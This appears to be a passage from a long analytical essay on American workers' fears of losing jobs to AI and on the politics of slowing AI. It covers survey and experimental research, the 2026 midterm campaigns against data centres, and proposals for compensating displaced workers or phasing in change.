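American workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. Workers who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. The researchers asked non-users only in the last of the six survey rounds.

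Fear of job loss also rose with hours of use. Among users of the same gender and of similar age, race, education and broad occupation, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing a job. Ten hours is a large difference, because the median user spent only five hours a week with AI.

The researchers also divided users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half, and compared what they used AI for.

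| Task | Share of more fearful users who use AI for it | Share of less fearful users who use AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn how much of their job AI can do by using it. Someone who drafts reports with it finds that it speeds up her work, while a programmer who watches it write software sees it doing the work she is paid to do.

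These fears exceed any job losses the researchers could find. Layoffs did not rise reliably in the occupations most exposed to AI. Job advertisements fell by 2.7% for every ten-point rise in AI adoption, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With another measure of exposure, the fall was a clear 11%. However, that measure uses data on how much people use AI, and companies may promote AI most where they are already cutting costs, so cost-cutting may explain some of the fall. The advertisement data end in February 2025, and the workers' earliest two-year forecasts run until 2027, so they may still come true.

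In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026), of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, reports a similar pattern in 5,145 employed Americans' answers to Pew survey questions about the next 20 years. Far more expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general (71%) than on themselves (40%). Among those who expected a major impact on workers in general, 59% of heavy AI users also expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Ford concludes that experience turns a distant worry into a personal one.

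That conclusion is hard to apply to today's AI. Pew conducted the survey in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Ford counts people as heavy users if they said they used AI at least several times a day, and most of them must have meant older kinds of AI. He also treats expecting a "major impact" as concern, although a worker who expects AI to double her productivity would give the same answer. He accepts that heavy users may have jobs that are more exposed to AI, or may use AI more because they already see its relevance to their work.

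### Why both results can be right

The British participants used ChatGPT far less than many of the American workers use AI. If using AI does cause fear at the rate Hartley and colleagues found, an extra half-hour every week would raise a worker's estimate of her chance of losing her job by about 0.16 percentage points. A single half-hour would presumably have a smaller effect, and no experiment on 1,041 people could detect such a small change.

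The tasks also differed. The British participants used AI for writing and reading, and in the American survey, people who used AI for writing tended to be less fearful. Someone can discover that ChatGPT is helpful by using it to write one awkward email, but to find out whether it could replace them, they have to try it on the main parts of their job, and probably try again as new versions come out.

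Those versions have improved greatly since July 2023, when people mostly used chatbots to answer questions and draft text. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by April 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If researchers repeated the British experiment with these agents, people might both like and fear AI more than they did in 2023.

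Heavy use may not cause fear at all. Hartley and colleagues compared workers within broad groups, one of which covers all computer and mathematical occupations. Suppose the programmers in this group use AI for 15 hours a week and see a 28% chance of losing their jobs, while the statisticians use it for five hours and see a 25% chance. Ten more hours of use would then go with a perceived risk of job loss 3 points higher, even if nobody's fear depended on how much they used AI. Some workers may also use AI more because they are afraid and want to keep up.

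Employers could help to test whether experience with AI changes people's attitudes to it. A company that plans to introduce an AI tool one office at a time could choose the order at random and survey all its staff every few months. If the staff with access became keener on the tool and more afraid for their jobs than those still waiting, experience with the tool would be the cause of both changes.

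### What happens when people learn about the risk

Information about AI is not always reassuring. In Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023), 4,284 American workers estimated their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average estimate was 35%. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of these workers the average risk that people in their occupation had reported in an earlier survey. This was good news for workers who had guessed higher and bad news for those who had guessed lower.

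Most of the effects came from workers who got bad news. When the figure was 50 to 100 points higher than their own estimate, they wanted income tax to be 4 percentage points higher on average, and the basic income they favoured more than doubled. They also became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. Good news had less effect, though it reduced support for government-funded retraining. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes facts will calm the public, but Golin and Rauh also cite an experiment by Arntz and colleagues in which people became less concerned after learning that automation had no overall effect on employment.

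Either fear of automation explains only part of why frightened workers want higher taxes, or many of them didn't believe the figure they were given. Among workers who received no information, those who saw no risk of losing their job favoured an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing it favoured about 33%. If fear alone caused that gap of at least 18 points, workers who raised their estimate of that risk by 50 points or more should have wanted taxes to be at least 9 points higher, but they wanted them only 4 points higher.

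Golin and Rauh gave workers figures from May 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The figures reflected other workers' beliefs rather than the actual abilities of machines. In their survey, people in food preparation and transport were among the most afraid. By 2026, Jacobs found that white-collar workers were more worried about AI than manual and service workers were. A similar experiment now could therefore give the bad news to different people and lead to different political demands.

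In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished paper from 2025, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models, the technology behind chatbots, performing the most frequent core task of the workers' own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for a tax on automation and for regulation of AI, but not for traditional redistribution. They describe the study only briefly, without giving the number of workers or the size of the effect, so the result deserves less weight than the others. Haslberger and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about the risks of technology made people keener to slow technological change but no keener on compensation.

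Anelli and colleagues' videos and the British experiment both gave people a close look at AI. But the British participants controlled the tool and used it on general office tasks, while the videos showed a machine doing the work each viewer does for a living. AI has also improved since 2025, and a video made today could show it completing a whole project instead of one task.

Warnings about when AI will be able to replace workers have had little effect on people's views. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Only the 2060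 date significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs, and none of the dates changed support for policies such as retraining or a basic income by much.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the most distant threat may have been the most worrying because people found 2060 more believable. That is plausible, since the public expects slower progress than experts do. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median answer was 2037 among the public and 2030 among experts. But the result for 2060 may also be partly chance. People who read the nearer dates did not differ significantly from those who read the distant one, so all three dates could have had the same small effect, which reached statistical significance for only one of them in this sample.

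In March 2024, a reader had to imagine AI taking jobs in 2026. Hartley and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and other large companies have since cited AI as a reason for layoffs. According to McClain and Park, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Beliefs that hardly changed when people read a short text have therefore shifted toward more worry over two years of news and experience.

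### Young people, who use AI most

In Ipsos's international survey, people under 35 were both the most excited and the most nervous about AI. If people came to accept AI simply by getting used to it, the age groups that use it most should be excited but not nervous.

American figures by age don't support a simple link between using AI and accepting it either. The table combines data on daily chatbot use from Gottfried and colleagues with data on public opinion from McClain and Park.

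| Age | Use chatbots daily, February 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2021 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 31% | 55% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 51% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 19% | 41% | 47% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 7% | 43% | 59% | 63% |

Concern rose most among adults under 30, by 24 points, although nearly a third of them now use chatbots every day. It also rose by 16 points among people aged 65 and over, few of whom use them that often. The oldest group is the most concerned about AI in daily life but the least likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs, so their concern is probably about something other than jobs.

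The share of Americans under 30 who were more excited than concerned about AI also fell, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 49. This is compatible with Ipsos's result because the two surveys treat mixed feelings differently. A student who is excited about AI but even more worried about finding a job would count as both excited and nervous in Ipsos's survey, but only as concerned in Pew's, which records only the stronger feeling.

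Young people may have stronger feelings of both kinds because AI will affect more of their lives. After allowing for how much workers used AI, Ford found that those aged 50 to 64 were about 10 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, and those aged 65 and over were about 20 points less likely. A 25-year-old has about 40 years of work ahead in which AI could advance or end her career, while a 63-year-old may retire before either happens.

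## Whether wariness limits what governments can do

Governments can ignore public worry about AI as long as it doesn't lose them votes. For worry to limit a government, voters who want AI slowed have to care enough to change their votes or join a campaign. They also need someone to blame and a party or group that promises to act.

Suppose that 64 of every 100 voters think AI is moving too fast, as in the AP-NORC poll, but only six are willing to switch parties over it. If four of the six already support the party that wants to slow AI, the other two switch to it from its rival. That moves the margin between the parties by four points, which would decide a close race but not change the result in a safe seat. If both parties took the same position on AI, the margin wouldn't move.

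### The petition experiment

In late 2024, politicians seemed to have little to lose by keeping quiet about AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI was not prominent in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. Yet in their survey of 11,418 adults in three countries, 64% of those who read no political message about AI said politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

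Respondents could also choose a petition to support on the website Change.org. An optimistic petition called for policies to promote AI, a pessimistic one for policies to protect workers, and a balanced one for both. About 43% of respondents said they would sign one of the three, but only about 3% of all respondents did.

That drop probably makes people look more apathetic than they were, because the polling company did not let the researchers put a link next to the question and respondents had to follow it at the end of the survey. Even 3% would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States if the whole population responded the same way. About half of signers chose the balanced petition, and 36% chose the pessimistic one.

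To test the effect of politicians talking about AI, the researchers also showed some respondents a statement by a fictitious politician before asking about intervention and petitions. The table compares their answers, in percentage points, with those of people who read no statement.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
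| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which would give politicians a reason to avoid the subject. But only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign. A populist campaigning against AI would use something like the pessimistic statement, which increased demand for intervention and did not clearly discourage signing, so he would gain support for his policy but no more activists.

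The researchers also suggest that parties have held back because nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers from AI will be, which a party would need to know before it could defend the losers.

### Data centres in the 2026 elections

More American voters considered AI a priority in 2026, but few ranked it first. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports a September survey in which 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than double the December share but far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on the day of the November midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

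Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, still became a campaign issue. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, and that Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported tighter regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

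Voters also opposed data centres in local ballots. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 measures on 3 November, of which voters decided 40 against data centres. They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven other measures that limited or opposed development, and rejected 13 measures that would have favoured data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

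These results overstate national opposition to data centres. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, nine were non-binding, and many probably reached the ballot because local opponents had already organised. Even so, 63% of the national electorate did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one, according to an October CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

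A person can oppose a local data centre and still want AI to develop quickly. In the same report, 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. But only 29% of them would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

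Data centres are easier to oppose than AI in the workplace. A rancher who fears for his water can find out which company wants to build and ask his local government to refuse permission. An accountant whose firm stops hiring juniors may not know whether AI is the reason, and her firm doesn't need government approval to buy AI software.

It is hard to tell whether opposition to data centres won anyone an election. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voter anger over them with helping Democrats to win. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to become Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory. But many Democratic candidates would have done well anyway, since the party gained a net 262 state legislative seats across the country, by Bonatesta's count. Data centres were also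 not among the top issues for most voters, according to the Associated Press.

Politicians still changed their positions. A candidate who fears losing a few thousand votes will change position without waiting to find out whether he would really lose them. David Crowley, now governor-elect of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium on data centres, then backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent. By August, more governors were shifting their stance or taking steps to restrict data centres, according to ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026).

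The AI industry's money did not prevent this. Much of it went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the vote. They spent about $75 million on the losing side of those races and $28 million on the winning side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The swing to the Democrats may have caused most of these losses, with AI playing little part.

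Campaign spending seemed to work better in a primary, though it may not have decided the result. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks of AI super PACs spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

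Battiston and colleagues' premise that parties do not take up AI as an issue was therefore out of date by November 2026, at least in the United States. Their finding that few people act on their worries about AI and jobs may still hold, because the campaigns were mostly about electricity, water and land.

### How AI has affected votes so far

AI could also influence elections through its effects on jobs, even if no one campaigns on AI. Earlier studies found that robots moved voters to the right, but research on AI gives conflicting results.

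AI adoption may have helped the left in the United States. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. For each occupation in a county, it calculated how much the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills had risen, and weighted the rise by the share of the county's workers in that occupation around 2009. For example, an occupation that employed 10% of workers and had a one percentage point rise in its share of AI advertisements would add 0.1 points to the county's score. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 0.1 points, raised the Democratic vote share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points.

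Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons. AI hiring was associated with a stronger local economy, and voters, especially moderates, rewarded the president's party for it. AI jobs also attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. The first effect would help Republicans under a Republican president. The second may only move Democratic voters between counties.

An effect of 3.4 points is surprisingly large for so few jobs. The measure uses each county's own job advertisements, so a county that was booming for some other reason could have hired more AI specialists and also given the president's party more votes. The result holds after adjustments for robots, imports, Covid-19 and broad local conditions, but these may not capture everything that made a county prosper. The study also measures demand for people with AI skills, so it can't show how voters would react if AI took their jobs.

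Workers in Western Europe whose jobs are exposed to AI tend to expect higher earnings and better prospects, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Ranjit Lall of the University of Oxford. Using observational and experimental data, he found that more exposed workers were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. A worker who expects AI to raise her salary has less reason to vote for higher taxes and benefits.

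Another European study reaches the opposite conclusion about populist politics. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* used the European Social Survey in 26 countries and found that workers more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. Its survey rounds began in 2016 and ended before ChatGPT's release, so few of these workers can have been reacting to AI as people know it now. The study measured exposure by matching AI patents to the tasks in each occupation. The choice of measure matters because *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

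Even losing a job to technology may not change how workers vote. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Borwein and colleagues, which found that job losses from automation and AI do less than offshoring to raise support for candidates who promise to protect workers. One likely reason is that offshoring gives voters someone to blame, such as a foreign competitor or the politicians who signed a trade deal. Antoniades and colleagues cite research in which workers attributed their economic insecurity to trade and immigration, not automation. They also note that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which centred on jobs lost to technology, won over few voters.

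AI may be easier to blame for lost jobs than earlier machines were. A few well-known companies develop it, and some of their leaders have publicly predicted large job losses. If employers name AI when they announce layoffs, voters will not have to work out the cause for themselves.

### Hall's threshold for a backlash

The political economist Andrew Hall thinks that Americans are anxious about AI but that a backlash would require job losses. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026), he defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies. He collected three years of state AI bills and found that the ones about work were modest. Most limited how employers monitor staff or use software to make decisions such as hiring and firing.

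Hall predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame. He admits the number is arbitrary, but bases it on research in which the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. By that estimate, a two-point rise before the 2028 election would reduce the Republican vote by about two points, a drop that would have made Trump lose in 2024.

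The research is mostly based on ordinary business cycles, in which output and employment tend to fall together. Hall worries about "jobless prosperity", in which AI makes the economy grow quickly while many people lose their jobs. He expects fury, because the losers would watch others get rich, although people who kept their jobs would be better off than in a recession and might forgive the government. He also points out that recessions swing many more votes than those of the people who lose their jobs, since voters react to what happens to their neighbours and relatives.

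Unemployment may never rise that much. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected a rate of around 5%, and 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

Voters banned data centres before unemployment rose. Hall had played down opposition to the centres, partly because the commentator Matthew Yglesias argued that it came more from people's dislike of building near their homes than from concern about AI. The November results are compatible with that argument. But a ban is also the kind of concrete, punitive policy that Hall describes as a backlash, so a backlash had begun in a form that his threshold does not cover.

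Two readers' replies to the essay suggest other reasons to doubt the threshold. One argues that when work becomes cheaper, companies usually take on more projects instead of cutting staff, just as nail guns made house frames cheaper without causing mass unemployment among framers. The other thinks knowledge workers may react to a collapse in their status as much as to lost income. In that case, a backlash could begin while unemployment was still low, if professionals found new jobs they considered beneath them.

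### Going ahead without compensation

Companies can adopt AI without a new law and without compensating workers who lose out, beyond existing unemployment benefits. Opponents therefore have to persuade a legislature to act, while supporters only have to block new legislation.

Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing AI. According to Fortune, he argues that China would gain an advantage if the US slowed down, though 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. The AI industry has spent heavily on candidates who share its views. Lall's results suggest that many workers exposed to AI may also be content not to slow it, as long as they expect it to raise their pay.

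The main obstacles are local authorities that refuse permission for data centres and, if many jobs disappear, the voters who lose them. Neither can easily stop a company from using AI in its own offices.

Politicians who prefer this approach can still promise that the government will help later if AI does a lot of damage. That promise is most believable if the damage is widespread. If AI puts 10% of voters out of work, either party would lose too many votes by ignoring them. Workers in a single ruined occupation with 0.2% of voters have less reason to believe that help will come, because both parties can ignore them without losing many votes.

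They also have reason to fear the winners' growing influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the companies they oversee. A company that could resist a tax today may be better able to resist it after ten more years of growth.

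### Compensating the losers

Some AI companies say they support compensation. Hall describes a paper in which OpenAI proposes a 32-hour working week without a pay cut, a tax on robots and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. Anthropic has suggested wealth funds, taxes on computing power and a programme for displaced workers, modelled on American aid to people who lose jobs to trade.

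Many voters support help for displaced workers, although people who fear for their own jobs are less keen on training than everyone else. The likely opponents are the companies and taxpayers who would pay, voters who think benefits go to the undeserving, and workers who expect to gain from AI. A government can overcome each of these groups, but it needs voters who care enough about compensating displaced workers to reward it with their votes.

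Hall thinks the companies' offers will fail. He argues that American social programmes have usually come out of political conflict, as when Franklin Roosevelt designed the New Deal of the 1930s under pressure from strikes and rival populists. People may also distrust a settlement drawn up by the companies that caused the problem. And if millions lose their jobs, he thinks they will demand far more than a shorter week, including bans on AI in some industries and a right for workers to refuse automation.

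These are reasons to doubt that an early offer would settle the matter, but the offer could still help people. A wealth fund that already owned shares in AI companies would pay displaced workers even if they later demanded more.

A promise of compensation is much more credible if the money is set aside in advance. Suppose AI companies promise to pay displaced workers $20 billion a year once AI has made the companies rich. Spending $1 billion on lobbying would then benefit the companies on average if it raised the chance of cancelling a single year's payment by more than five percentage points. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the people who lose from a reform doubt the winners' promises for the same reason. If the companies had already given shares to a public fund, they would have to persuade the government to return the shares, which would be harder to defend in public.

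In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, applied a similar idea to data centres. They approved a measure that requires developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees to the community to qualify for certain tax incentives. Such a guarantee protects residents even if they don't trust the developer, because the community can claim money if the developer breaks its commitments.

Hall prefers commitments that take effect automatically. AI companies would agree now to share their profits and compensate people for lost jobs, but only if measured unemployment reached a set level. This avoids a fight over how many jobs AI will destroy, since a company that expects few losses should be willing to sign. The deal should also be easier to reach before anyone knows whether the companies will have to pay.

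The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger for aid, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose a town has 100 people in the labour force, 95 of them employed and five unemployed. AI then eliminates four jobs. If all four workers look for new ones, unemployment rises from 5% to 9%, enough to trigger aid set to start after a two-point rise. If all four give up looking, the town has five unemployed people in a labour force of 96, a rate of 5.2%, and the four workers receive nothing.

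The economists in Hall's essay expect something like the second case. If AI advances rapidly, they forecast only slightly higher unemployment but a larger fall in the share of people who work or look for work. A trigger based on the share of people with a job would respond to both cases, but also to early retirement and longer education. Either kind of trigger would require evidence that AI caused the change, and Hall wants AI companies to concentrate on providing the data for this.

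### Phasing change in

Introducing change gradually can prevent layoffs because some workers retire or leave in the meantime. Suppose AI reduces the number of workers that an occupation needs from 100,000 to 80,000, 4% of the workforce retires or leaves every year, and employers hire nobody new. If employers make the change in one year, 96,000 workers remain and 16,000 lose their jobs. If they take five years, about 81,500 remain and only 1,500 lose their jobs.

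Young people bear much of the harm, because the occupation hires nobody for five years. A 22-year-old who trained for it has not lost a job, so would not qualify for most schemes that compensate displaced workers. Phasing in a change could therefore satisfy established workers while confirming the fears of younger ones, unless the government also helped them find a first job.

Voters seem receptive to a timetable for workplaces. Most preferred a careful approach in the poll that Balara describes, though neither that question nor similar ones mentioned a timetable. Unions would have an obvious reason to support one, but employers would have reason to resist, because a company that waits five years could lose customers to one that doesn't. An industry-wide rule would remove that fear among domestic competitors, but not for companies that compete with foreign firms.

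A scheduled delay would make workers less reliant on promises. Each year of delay gives them another year's pay, and a later government can't take back the years they have already worked. That government could still shorten the timetable, and workers could press for an extension as the deadline approached. If both sides expected the schedule to change, it would do little to help either plan.

Local data-centre rules already work somewhat like this. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Crowley is considering rules for Wisconsin that would require developers to show community support for a project before they build. These rules control the pace of construction, but they do not help a worker whose employer rents computing power from another state.

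### Slowing development

A large majority of people support slowing AI as a whole in principle, judging by the AP-NORC poll. Even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune. Companies may find it easier to ask for a rule that binds their rivals than to slow down alone.

Opponents of slowing AI development are fewer but hold more powerful positions. Trump can veto federal legislation until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. His supporters would not push him to change course, since they preferred continued development to a pause by two to one in the CNBC poll. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so they can hold hearings and put limits on AI into spending bills. But a law requiring companies to slow down would need many Republican votes.

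States and towns can act without the president's consent, though a ban may only send the data centre elsewhere. If a company needs ten sites and 100 counties would suit it, bans in 30 still leave it 70 to choose from. Bans start to reduce the number of data centres built when they cover most of the places with enough power and water, or when whole states adopt them. In CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026), Wall Street analysts say the Democrats' victories could slow the spread of data centres in some parts of the country. Companies could still build abroad or get more out of the computers they have.

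AI companies have already begun to offer concessions. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centres and asked lawmakers for clear rules. A company that offers to pay for its own electricity may win over residents who worry about their bills, but the offer doesn't address the concerns of people who oppose data centres because they want AI development to slow down.

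A slowdown requires companies and governments to trust others' promises, but it doesn't require workers to trust a promise of money. Each company has to believe that its rivals will hold back too, and the United States would need similar confidence in China. Companies also have to believe that the government will lift the limits once it has rules in place. Otherwise, they will fight a temporary pause as hard as they would fight a ban.

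Slowing AI would also hurt some people. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that towns could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Those towns know what they would lose and can demand compensation, unlike patients whose treatments would be delayed.
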